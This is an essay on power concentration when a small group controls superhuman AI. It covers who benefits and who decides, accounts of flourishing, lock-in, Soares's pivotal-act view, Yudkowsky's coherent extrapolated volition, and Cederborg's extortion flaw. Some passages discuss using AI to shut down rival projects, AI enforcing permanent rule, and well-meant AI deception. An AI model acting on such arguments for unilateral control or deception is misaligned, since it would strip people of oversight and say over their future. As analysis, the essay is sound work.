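# Human wonder, flourishing and fair shares when a small group controls superhuman AI

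## The problem of a good future in the hands of a few

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and research. When it first exists, a small group may well control it, whether the leaders of a company, a few officials, or a state. Nobody will have picked these people, the holders, to steer everyone else's future. They may be unlike most of humanity, and their early decisions may outlast them. The problem is whether the future can still be good for people in general, and by what principle people should share the benefits.

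The benefits could be very large. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume without arguing for it that machines far cleverer than people will arrive this century. In their scenario, cheap machines take over almost all human labour, including research, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. People might live much longer and in better health, and might understand themselves and one another better. Timing also matters, because anyone who dies before the change gets none of these benefits.

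*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government, either because an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or because an elected leader teams up with a leading company. Scenarios that involve only a company leader come to about 8%, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are gut estimates, partly fed through a simple model, and the reasoning about governments is more useful than the percentages. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but grants that power might stay spread out if rapid AI progress stalls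 or rivals catch up.

### Who builds the leading models, and who directs them

In June, Cotra (2026) judged in *Could a company overpower nations?* that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were within a few months of one another. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A ranking by users' blind votes that month had only Google, Meta and Anthropic in its top ten, and the best Chinese model in 22nd place (IT之家, 2026, *AI 大模型周榜*).

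The hardware is just as concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

Within a company, even fewer people hold control. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and Wise (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* that its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power. Their control is not absolute, because a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The philosopher Will MacAskill agreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that even in the leading companies, a few people have primary responsibility for a model's character.

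The small group of leading AI companies could still grow. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese firms. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, thinks the market's structure is still open, and in one of his four scenarios costs fall sharply and more companies reach the frontier.

### Who decides, who benefits, and what a good life is

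Complaints about concentration tend to mix the question of who benefits with the question of who decides, and the two need separate answers. In November 2026 The Tribune's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power* reported warnings from two officials. Debjani Ghosh, of the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, feared that checks and balances weaken when a few companies and individuals grow too influential, which is at least partly a concern about who decides. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, feared that a few companies would capture too much of the money. A high tax on AI profits, paid out to everyone, would meet Barr's concern but do almost nothing about Ghosh's.

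Suppose that one ruler holds the only superhuman AI. She consults nobody, but divides everything it produces equally among all living people, including herself. Everyone benefits, but it does not follow that she has any right to decide, or that anyone could stop her if she changed her mind. Equal division also leaves open what a good life consists of, and therefore what she ought to be dividing. She could give people pills that make them content, or she could give them free time, hard problems and people to work on them with, and the shares would be equal either way.

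Conversely, giving everyone a say in how to divide the AI's output does not guarantee that everyone benefits. If every adult on Earth voted on the division, sixty per cent could vote to give the other forty per cent nothing.

An 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, opens with a less clear-cut scenario. Americans still hold elections, and the candidate who offers the most appealing material handouts wins. People are happy to go along because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear and which ideologies they adopt. People can therefore have a genuine vote without having a say in these decisions, if somebody else has arranged what they know and want.

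It may also be that no human decides what the future looks like. In December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* described a new round of argument over what people would do with a superintelligence that shared their aims. Many participants rejected handing the future over to AI, but many also conceded that strong forces would push towards a handover anyway and that the known alternatives looked worse in some way.

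Bostrom and colleagues deliberately keep some of these questions apart. They sort the aims of policy into efficiency (the size of the pie), allocation, population and process. Allocation is close to the question of who benefits, and process to the question of who decides. They try not to take a side on what is ultimately worth having. Instead, they start from the weight *X* that a person now gives to some aim, such as economic equality, and ask what weight *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) the same person should give it in the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would bring. If the function simply added a fixed amount to *X*, egalitarians and their opponents should both shift in the same direction, but they would still disagree about how much equality matters. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a function that behaved differently for every ideology would be just a lookup table. At most, the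 method can show people with different values which way to shift their views, but not which final view is right.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, of May 2026, takes a position on each of these questions, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). He wants the whole community to share in the benefits of innovation, and he wants tax systems that take more from those who have more. He insists on wider discussion of the ethical constitutions that some companies write for their models, because he thinks making AI more moral won't be enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. He also believes that people often flourish through their limitations, including old age and illness, and he criticises transhumanists who hope to overcome them. One can agree with him about taxes and constitutions and still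 hope for a much longer life.

### Three gaps between the holders and everyone else

The few who control the AI are unrepresentative if they differ from humanity as a whole in background, values or interests. Any of these differences can exist without the others, though people often treat them as one complaint ("they are not like us").

A background gap is a difference in where people come from and how they have lived, including their country, language, class, schooling, age, sex and religion. It usually does harm through ignorance. A holder who has never farmed dry land or waited two years for a visa may wreck something useful while meaning well. A values gap is a difference in what people think is right or worth having, and more information may not close it. Two people who agree on every fact can still rank liberty and equality, or humans and animals, differently. An interests gap is a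 difference in what people stand to gain or lose. A holder may know what others need, agree that they ought to have it, and still do better for himself by keeping it.

Anthropic's founders illustrate the difference between values and interests. The company's filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That claim about their competence and values may be true, but it has no bearing on their interests. According to Financial Express, each of the seven held more than 240 million shares, including some options, at the end of September 2026, and KSL gives an expected valuation for the company of $1.5 trillion. Even if their values matched everyone's exactly, they would still share their financial interests with very few people.

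These gaps also have different remedies. Hiring from more countries narrows the background gap but does little about the interests gap, particularly if the new hires also receive shares. A binding promise to give the money away narrows the interests gap but not the values gap, because the donor still chooses the cause. Opinion surveys can measure part of the values gap.

### What it would be for people to do well

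Flourishing here means a life going well for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what that takes, and their disagreement matters in practice once somebody proposes to supply flourishing. It helps to ask what the ruler who shares everything would have to provide under each account.

The simplest account is hedonism, the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. It is appealing because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person who never feels any better for it. Hedonism would make the ruler's job easy, perhaps too easy, because a pleasant illusion counts for as much as an equally pleasant truth. The contentment tablets would be enough if they worked and had no side effects.

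On the desire account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Most defenders restrict this to the wants people would have if they were well informed. The account allows for differences between people, and it doesn't require the ruler to know better than her subjects. Its weakness is that wants adapt, so someone who grew up with very little may have learned to want very little. A ruler with superhuman AI could also change what her subjects want instead of providing what they want now. In his 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill already worries that AI systems may be affecting what their users think about politics and ethics.

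Objective list accounts hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The lists usually include knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. These accounts explain why a cheerful person whose friends all secretly despise him seems to be missing something. But somebody has to write the list, and if the holders write it, the values gap returns.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed measuring what people are actually able to do and to be instead. They call these real opportunities capabilities. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting eats as little as a person who is starving, but could choose to eat. Sen and Nussbaum meant capabilities mainly as a standard for what societies should secure, and this standard can be combined with one of the other accounts. Nussbaum names ten central capabilities, among them the use of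 one's senses, imagination and thought, and control over one's environment, which includes taking part in political choices. Sen leaves the contents of any such list to public reasoning.

Under this last account, the questions separated above overlap. If a generous ruler consults nobody, the ruler's subjects lack part of what they are owed on Nussbaum's list, however much they receive. On Sen's view, they lack the discussion that would establish what they ought to receive. An account of the good life can therefore partly answer the question of who decides. Hedonism implies almost nothing about that question, so a person's opinion of the benevolent ruler will depend a good deal on which account they started from.

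Wonder is a useful test case because the accounts treat it differently. It is absorbed attention to something that seems remarkable and is not yet understood, together with a wish to understand it. Someone who enjoys fireworks without caring how they work is not experiencing wonder, and neither is someone looking up a train time, who wants to know something unremarkable. Philosophers since Plato have put wonder at the start of inquiry. A hedonist values it when it feels good and would consider a better-feeling substitute an improvement. On the desire account, it matters to those who want it. An objective list may include it as a separate good or as part of knowledge. For Nussbaum, people should be able to exercise imagination and thought, whether or not they choose to.

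### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which later people can no longer change the values or rulers of an earlier time. Some reigns have been long, but none was clearly a lock-in, because rulers die, heirs quarrel, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders. Superhuman AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials, and it need not grow old. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, concentrated power would probably reinforce itself, because those who have it would use their advantage in AI to secure their position.

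MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list value lock-in and the concentration of power as separate challenges. The separation is sensible, since a coup could replace the rulers while every AI system kept applying the values its makers gave it, and a ruling family could stay in power for centuries while its opinions drifted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even if no group seeks power, competition could push people out of one role after another in the economy, government and culture until the loss of human influence was effectively irreversible.

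Lock-in would be dangerous even if the people in control were decent. The Catholic Church did not fully denounce slavery until the nineteenth century, under Leo XIII, and Religion News Service reports that the present pope asks pardon for it. If a council of learned and sincere churchmen had gained the power in 1700 to fix their moral views for all time, they would have made their tolerance of slavery permanent in good faith. Some things, such as a ban on slavery, arguably do deserve to be permanent, but a group could safely choose them only if it could tell which of its convictions were right.

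Anthropic has faced a small version of the same difficulty. According to KSL, the company wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", but its directors must follow the provisions on public benefit even if someone who does not share the mission acquires the trust's controlling stock. A legislature can still change the law that gives a corporate charter its force, but there might be nobody who could do so if a superhuman AI enforced the charter.

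### Where the positions divide

There are four main responses to this problem. Some people hold that a small group may act first if it then returns the choice about the future to everyone. Others hold that every person has a claim to the benefits, which leaves open how to divide them. A third camp objects that treating people well is not enough if they have no say in it, and a fourth wants power to stay divided so that people with different values can bargain with one another. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the small group would share. If it reliably would, letting it act first looks much less reckless, though the objection about having no say is as strong as before. It also matters how far the outcome depends on whose values guide the AI. If most people would want roughly the same things after enough reflection, an unrepresentative group is a smaller worry. If they would not,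 the case for bargaining is stronger. Finally, it matters whether wonder and flourishing are things that one person can provide to another at all. If they are not, a ruler who tries to share everything without consulting anyone will fail to share them.

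## The view that a small group may act if it returns the choice to everyone

On this view, a few people may use superhuman AI to get the world out of danger without asking anyone else, provided that they do not then decide what the world should become. Nate Soares defends this view in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. He wrote the essay for people who object that no small group should have so much control over the future, and he partly agrees with them.

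Soares argues that once people know how to build superhuman AI, a single careless project could kill everyone. Ideally, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the transition, but none exists, and he doubts that design by committee would go well, judging by how existing committees perform. The task therefore falls to whoever is able to perform what he calls a pivotal act, a drastic step that removes the danger, such as using a limited AI to shut down every rival project. He argues that if everyone who could do this held back out of modesty, the world would end anyway.

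He then says the group must not lock in anyone's present morals, including its own. So it should end the danger, and the time pressure that comes with it, before anyone makes a lasting decision. It should then hand the question of how to shape the future to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth.

Emergencies justify some acts that would otherwise be indefensible. If a ship's captain collapses near the rocks, a passenger who can steer may take the wheel, though she may not choose a new port. The argument that a small group may act if it returns the choice to everyone has the same form, and it is sound within limits. It assumes the group can control its AI, but Soares thinks that by far the most likely outcome is that developers fail to do so and everyone dies. The argument also depends on how the emergency came about. A company that races to build superhuman AI helps cause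 the danger it then cites as its reason for taking charge, which weakens its justification.

One commenter on the essay thought Soares had conceded too much, and asked why a small group shouldn't decide how the future goes if it decides well. The commenter cited the end of slavery and the end of smallpox, among other examples, as wise decisions that did not look like worldwide collaborations. Smallpox is a poor example, since the World Health Organization ran the campaign and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it during the Cold War. A defender of the essay replied that a single worldwide project could take as long as it needed, because no competitor could overtake it, and that people should have some say over risks to their own lives.

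Soares is fairly confident that a group would hand over the choice if it ever got that far. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, and he thinks anyone competent enough to save the world is more likely than average to notice this. As evidence, he says all the serious alignment researchers he knows (people who work on making AI do what it should) are trying not to leave their fingerprints on the future. That is some evidence about a small circle in 2022, but much weaker evidence about heads of government, who figure in most of the risk that nonplus estimated. A later section covers whether such people would keep a promise to hand over.

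### Waiting before deciding

The philosopher Toby Ord calls the period between the rescue and the decision the long reflection. *What is existential security* quotes the strategy for humanity from his book *The Precipice*, in which people first reach existential security, then reflect for a long time, and only then try to achieve their potential. Existential security is a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. The risk must stay low because even small risks add up over time. A yearly risk of one in a thousand leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand.

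The rescue therefore takes longer than the phrase "pivotal act" suggests. Somebody has to keep preventing dangerous projects for as long as the reflection lasts, and so holds enormous power while everyone else is thinking. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, warns that shutting down all competitors might not gain much time, because of what he calls internal time pressure. Suppose a coalition of governments controls the AI. A president whose term ends soon, or a majority that sees its share of the vote shrinking, may want to settle the future now, even though nobody outside the coalition threatens them.

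The reflection may not have to be long, since a superhuman AI on our side could perhaps do several centuries of moral philosophy in a few hours. Soares accepts this, and says that a short reflection is better than a long one if it is enough. Digital copies of human minds, or AI systems that people have good reason to trust, could do much of the work. But speed can't give people their own understanding of the result. If an AI reports that humanity would, on reflection, abolish private property, and people go along because the AI is usually right, they are obeying the AI without having done the reflection themselves.

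### What Fred asked for and what he wanted

Soares avoids detailed plans for the handover in the essay because he finds that people hear any such plan as one more faction's programme. He expects people who think hard about the question to reinvent some ideas of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares works. The main one is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed it as the goal of a superintelligence. Roughly, the AI should do what humans would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together.

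Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred chose A only to get the diamond. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him.

With the boxes, one fact makes all the difference. To extrapolate a person's volition about larger matters, the AI would have to work out what they would want after several changes:

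- They know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They think faster, which also covers thinking better. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition does not include the murder.
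- They have grown up farther together. People's values develop through contact with other people, so the AI should not imagine each person maturing alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky tries to measure three ways that extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At a short distance, you would agree as soon as somebody explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a long education, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

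Yudkowsky forbids people to extrapolate one another's volition beyond a short distance, because they are bad at it and have evolved a strong taste for running other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and no one should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thinks an AI needs different precautions. Perhaps it does, but if a few holders have built the AI, they have also chosen how it extrapolates, and Fred cannot tell a correct medium-distance extrapolation from a self-serving one.

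### From one person to everybody

People's extrapolated volitions may conflict, so CEV acts only where they cohere. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread and no strong disagreement. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them. If 60% of humanity had a slight, muddled preference for something and 10% were strongly and clearly against it, the 10% might cancel out the 60%.

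Yudkowsky also thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our selves in the unimaginably distant future would attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. That would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it might still be a good reason to stop anybody from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Preventing something rules out only a small share of possible futures, while requiring something confines everyone to a small share. He therefore wants spread, muddle and distance to weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". If the three together are too great, the AI should leave the matter pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

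People's wishes may cohere to some extent because some disagreements come from mistakes of fact, or from impulses that people would rather not have. Yudkowsky also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi, add up. This helps only when the hatred is mutual and fairly equal. If most of the world despised one small sect, very little would cancel, and the sect would have to hope that its enemies improved a great deal on reflection. The reasons to doubt that people's values converge in this way are part of the case for divided power.

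CEV is a starting procedure, which Yudkowsky calls an "initial dynamic". The programmers only have to make it good enough to work out what procedure people would prefer. Humanity's extrapolated volition could then replace it with another kind of AI, a legislature, a constitution, or nothing at all. This is how CEV returns the choice to everyone. Yudkowsky dislikes lists of moral principles for AI because people would be stuck with any mistakes in them.

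This attitude weakens his own safeguards. Two days after writing the essay, he realised that rules requiring broad agreement would also make those rules hard to remove. He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence, including the protection for the strong-minded 10% and the easier "no", to auxiliary rules for a pleasant world to live in. They belong in the starting procedure only if they don't get in the way of rewriting it. This makes CEV's protection of minorities optional, which matters to anyone who likes CEV for that reason.

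The programmers' remaining power is mostly to stop the AI, not to steer it. They might appoint a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looks at the result before the AI acts and can only say yes or no. If the result is dreadful, they may try a different procedure, up to three in all. Yudkowsky calculates that this would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on which he later developed the idea, suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing from the refusal that could tempt them to adjust the outcome. A judge is a safeguard, but could also reject a good result. If the ancient Greeks had built such an AI, they might have been appalled that its plans included so few glorious deaths in battle.

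The page also says that nobody should attempt CEV with their first superhuman AI, because CEV is far too complicated. The first should be a limited system that does a fairly simple task to end the immediate danger. The builders could agree in advance to attempt CEV next, which fits the two stages that Soares describes.

### Dennis and the hostile programmers

Yudkowsky expected people to complain that CEV only imposes his own idea of fairness, when a man called Dennis, for example, might think it fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky replied by asking the objector for advice on what to do with the AI, and said he would delete the objector's name from it. "Give the world to me" then leaves him with nothing to act on, and nobody except Dennis has any reason to recommend giving the world to Dennis, so even a selfish person's best advice is to ignore claims like his. Yudkowsky added that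 the people who raise this objection always speak on Dennis's behalf, because they would have to defend the claim if they made it for themselves.

This is a good reason for bystanders not to support Dennis, but it gives him no reason to step aside if he already has the AI, because he needs neither advice nor support. Arbital has a related argument with the same limit. If Alice wants the AI to extrapolate only her wishes, she has to persuade Carol and Evelyn that the result would match their own extrapolated wishes better than Bob's would. It is easier for them all to agree on extrapolating everyone. The page compares their disagreement to one between two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Both would hate to split the difference, but they could agree to let an AI work out the answer from the evidence.

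That reasoning persuades people who need one another's consent. A company leader needs engineers, investors and a tolerant government for years before the AI is superhuman, but may need none of them afterwards. Arbital sensibly recommends setting up commitments and checks early, while nobody knows what the AI would conclude and so whether they would lose by it.

Yudkowsky's other argument is addressed to builders who fear they might be wrong. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to worry about ruining the future of Islam. One of them asks what advice would keep even an atheist American Jew from doing lasting harm if he were building one. Telling him to study the Qur'an would be useless, since he would never do it. They need advice he could accept, and they can persuade him by showing that he would want them to follow it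 too. So they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more and had grown up with everyone else. Since they can't get him to include only Muslims in the extrapolation, they would tell him to include the whole world, and Yudkowsky takes this advice himself.

A programmer can admit that he might be wrong and still refuse to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. He would prefer that al-Qaeda extrapolate humanity's wishes rather than its own, because he likes humanity's better. But that doesn't oblige him to do the same if he can think of a better group, such as the living winners of the scientific Nobel prizes. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, as if they did not know who they would turn out to be, whereas real programmers know who they are.

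The programmer doesn't know which of his moral convictions are mistaken, and that matters more than his name. This gives him a reason to extrapolate his own wishes, but no reason to include anybody else's. If his wiser self would want to include everyone, the AI can find that out by extrapolating him alone. Otherwise, including them would be a mistake by his own standards. Arbital concedes much of this. Its opening reasons for leaving animals out of CEV are that including them might be an error and that they might turn out to want something horrible, and the page admits that the same reasons would justify leaving out everyone except the builders. Yudkowsky's deciding reasons for including other people are that he doesn't want to be a jerk or start a fight.

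Soares guesses that it would make little or no difference whether the AI extrapolated him alone or all of humanity, because his extrapolated self would probably choose to extrapolate everyone. That is plausible for someone who already cares about fairness, but if the person controlling the AI doesn't, the same process might produce a better-informed tyrant.

Avoiding a fight could at least appeal to a selfish holder, since people he includes have less reason to stop him. But as a reader points out in a comment on Arbital, this does not lead to equal shares. A holder who only wants to avoid opposition would give each person just enough influence to keep them from defecting, and researchers, investors and regulators would hold out for much more than one vote in eight billion. So neither Dennis nor the hostile programmers give a holder who is indifferent to fairness a reason to treat people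 as equals.

### Why a collective, and who belongs to it

An AI could instead give each person their own extrapolated wish, so nobody would have to submit to a majority. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good arrangement to end up with, but a bad one to start from. It needs rules for resolving conflicts between wishes and for deciding who counts as an individual. No individual could rewrite those rules for everybody, so the programmers would have to get them right the first time. A collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, but the change can't be made in the other direction.

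What happens to a baby could depend heavily on such rules. A six-month-old does not want to become an adult human being, though other people want that for her. If the AI extrapolated only what was in her mind, it might turn her into something like an extremely capable infant, and under a strictly individual scheme her parents could not object. Yudkowsky is inclined to stop this, but he isn't certain that people in the thirty-second century would agree with him.

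Only a majority could replace collective rule with individual rule, and the majority might prefer things as they are. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure to prevent this, because he says he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. But a member of the 20% might prefer seven good rights and three bad ones to no rights at all, even knowing that the bad ones could be permanent.

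Arbital proposes a more elaborate remedy for a case in which most people, even after reflection, would be happy to own artificial beings as slaves. The AI would extrapolate what everyone would want, then separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and let them accept or reject the first result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore the welfare of others if they had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and if they still objected, the AI would shut down. This is roughly fair, since someone who thinks it fine to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others unilaterally leave that part of him out. But the contributors are the same unrepresentative few whom CEV was meant to keep from deciding, and even without the power to edit the result, they would have a veto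 over everyone's future.

The AI would extrapolate the wishes of every human being now alive, including small children, people in uncontacted tribes, and any frozen patients whom doctors might one day revive. These groups can't object to being left out, but Arbital considers it worse to ignore living people than dead ones, and they will be there to see the future that the AI brings about. The dead are excluded. If it would be fair to include the physicist Leo Szilard, the living can decide to include him, and in the meantime he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Animals are also excluded, partly because nobody knows what an extrapolated wasp or wolf would want, and partly because they neither support the project nor get angry at its builders.

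Future people come up only in a reader's comment, in which a woman with many children wants to count the generations to come. In the 2004 essay, future people matter a great deal, but only as people whose lives are at stake, while the "six billion" people then alive were to make at least some of the key decisions.

I don't think these reasons fit together well. If people count because they could make trouble, then babies and uncontacted tribes should not count. If they count because ignoring them would be unkind, it is hard to see why elephants and children born next year don't count too. The best reply is that those left out can rely on the people who care about them. Few people would gain much from cruelty to animals in a world with superhuman AI, so a small minority who felt strongly could prevent it. But that requires the AI to give extra weight to strong feelings, which is dangerous.

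### Is any procedure neutral?

A commenter on Soares's essay objected that no neutral procedure exists for working out what people would want on reflection. The objection does not depend on how much people differ, because one could extrapolate the same people in many ways. The results would vary with what information they received first, how fast they changed, and whether the AI exposed them to extreme experiences. Choosing the best method is itself a value judgement, so the chooser's values influence the result. The commenter found this acceptable as long as nobody denied it.

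A defender of Soares answered that nobody had claimed to be neutral between the values of humans and those of termites. The aim was to avoid favouring the operator's present values over those of other humans, or over those people would hold if they understood more. The defender also guessed that few arbitrary choices would affect the questions with the highest stakes. People may never agree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but they can eat different flavours, and the defender expected them to agree on whether to enslave people. Another commenter went further and argued that if moral facts are part of the natural world, a procedure for finding them might be as neutral as any in science.

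Yudkowsky had already granted most of the objection in 2004. He wrote that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind, as long as the world was a nice place to live. Someone whom one of those procedures treated badly would find it harder to share his attitude.

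The objection shows that a small group could not entirely avoid influencing the outcome, but it is weaker against the claim that some groups would influence it far less than others. Whoever convenes a constitutional assembly influences the constitution by deciding how to allocate seats, but has much less influence than someone who writes it alone. Outsiders should therefore examine the choice of procedure at least as closely as the holders' intentions. They would need to do so before the AI runs, because the people who designed the extrapolation will probably find its results reasonable.

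*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the whole approach. It describes CEV as the most perfect expression of an assumption common in alignment research, that humanity has a hidden common goal which AI must help it discover. If there is no such goal, people who disagree need ways of living together, which better extrapolation will not supply. CEV's defenders can reply that the procedure allows for finding no common goal, in which case the AI stops. But that would leave the group controlling the AI where it was before, with a great deal of power and no agreed way to give it back.

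### A parliament that rewards cruelty

To settle conflicts between people's extrapolated wishes, Arbital borrowed an idea from Nick Bostrom. He had suggested that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right might imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain. In CEV, the delegates would represent people. If talks failed, the AI would pick one delegate at random and do whatever that delegate wanted. Because even a tiny minority might win the draw, the majority would have a reason to make concessions to it. A vegan, for example, could hope to protect animals by giving up influence over other things.

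In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital acknowledging a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had found in the procedure. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, while the other 99% want a heaven for all. Heaven is worth +1, hell −100 and an empty future 0. If talks fail, an ordinary person has a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, for an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty future. The cruel 1% can therefore demand the whole future for themselves in exchange for not hurting anyone, and everyone else is better off accepting. A person who wanted only mild harm could extort much less, so crueler people get more influence under the procedure.

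This is barely a problem in Bostrom's original parliament, because its delegates represent moral theories that one person takes seriously, and such delegates seldom want to torture each other. Among eight billion people, as Cederborg observes, some certainly do want to hurt others. One obvious repair he examines is to let the delegates vote only for changes that make nobody worse off. But with billions of people, anything the AI might do, including nothing, would make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options to vote on. Another is to drop the random draw and let majorities win. A bloc of 51% who thought it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% would then get its way, however weak that preference was, because it would no longer risk anything by refusing to compromise.

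A stranger defect of adding up everyone's preferences on a common scale is that one person with unusual preferences can outvote everyone else. Suppose that the AI scores every option for every person, then rescales the scores so that each person's vary by the same amount (a variance of 1). Bob cares about exactly one option out of *n* and regards all the others as equally worthless. After rescaling, his favourite scores about √*n* above the rest. For an ordinary person who likes half of the options and dislikes half, the gap between good and bad is only 2. Bob therefore outvotes *N* ordinary people whenever √*n* is greater than 2*N*, even if they all consider his favourite the worst option. For eight billion people, that takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> options, a number that is easy to reach if the options include every possible design for a successor AI.

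Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. A very capable AI will be good at getting whatever outcome it aims for, so what matters most to an ordinary man called Steve is which preferences about him the AI adopts. If the AI takes its goals from a group of billions, Steve has no meaningful influence over those preferences. Cederborg wants everyone to have such influence over preferences that concern them, and argues that no AI that simply does what a group wants can provide it. For example, an AI that did provide it could ignore other people's wishes about Steve unless those wishes came from concern for his welfare or he agreed to let them count.

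That would be one of the built-in rights that Yudkowsky refused to write, and his reason still has some force. A rule about preferences that concern Steve would need a definition of what concerns him, and people who share a river or a child will not agree on one. But the alternative has fared badly. In the same note, Yudkowsky writes that anyone who can't reliably spot a flaw like the one in the parliament, possibly himself included, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He adds that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try it, however long they deliberate. This is a problem for Soares's position but does not refute it. The holders could still end the danger and wait, but they could not promise that a trustworthy way of returning the choice would be ready when they had finished.

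### Proposals from 2026

Two recent papers keep the idea that AI should aim at something better than people's present wishes, but give up the search for a single answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes AI that supports human flourishing now, while people are building and using it. The paper does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and it expects a messy collection of actors to keep pursuing different goals. This picture of the present is more realistic than one in which a single superintelligence waits for instructions, but the paper offers little guidance to a group that gains decisive power, which is the case CEV was meant for.

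*Position* (2026) comes closer to that case. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that the AI must respect whatever people want, and leaves everything above the floor to a plurality of values. It argues that these make almost any goal easier to reach, much as Rawls thought that certain basic goods are useful whatever one's plan of life. Accuracy and competence are already part of CEV, since an AI must know more than people do to work out what they would want if they knew more. People can also test an AI's accuracy and competence today, but they have nothing to check an extrapolated volition against.

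Honesty and lawfulness are more controversial. The paper grants that idealised humanity might approve of some well-meant deception, in which case CEV would deceive people and an AI with the floor would not. Yudkowsky also made fun of would-be designers who arrive with "Four Great Moral Principles", and the floor has four principles. But a ban on deceiving people is easier to defend than most permanent rules, because people who know what the AI is doing are more likely to notice that some other rule was a mistake. Lawfulness is less useful when a few people control the AI, because if they also control the legislature, an AI that always obeys the law will obey them.

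## The view that everyone has a claim to the benefits

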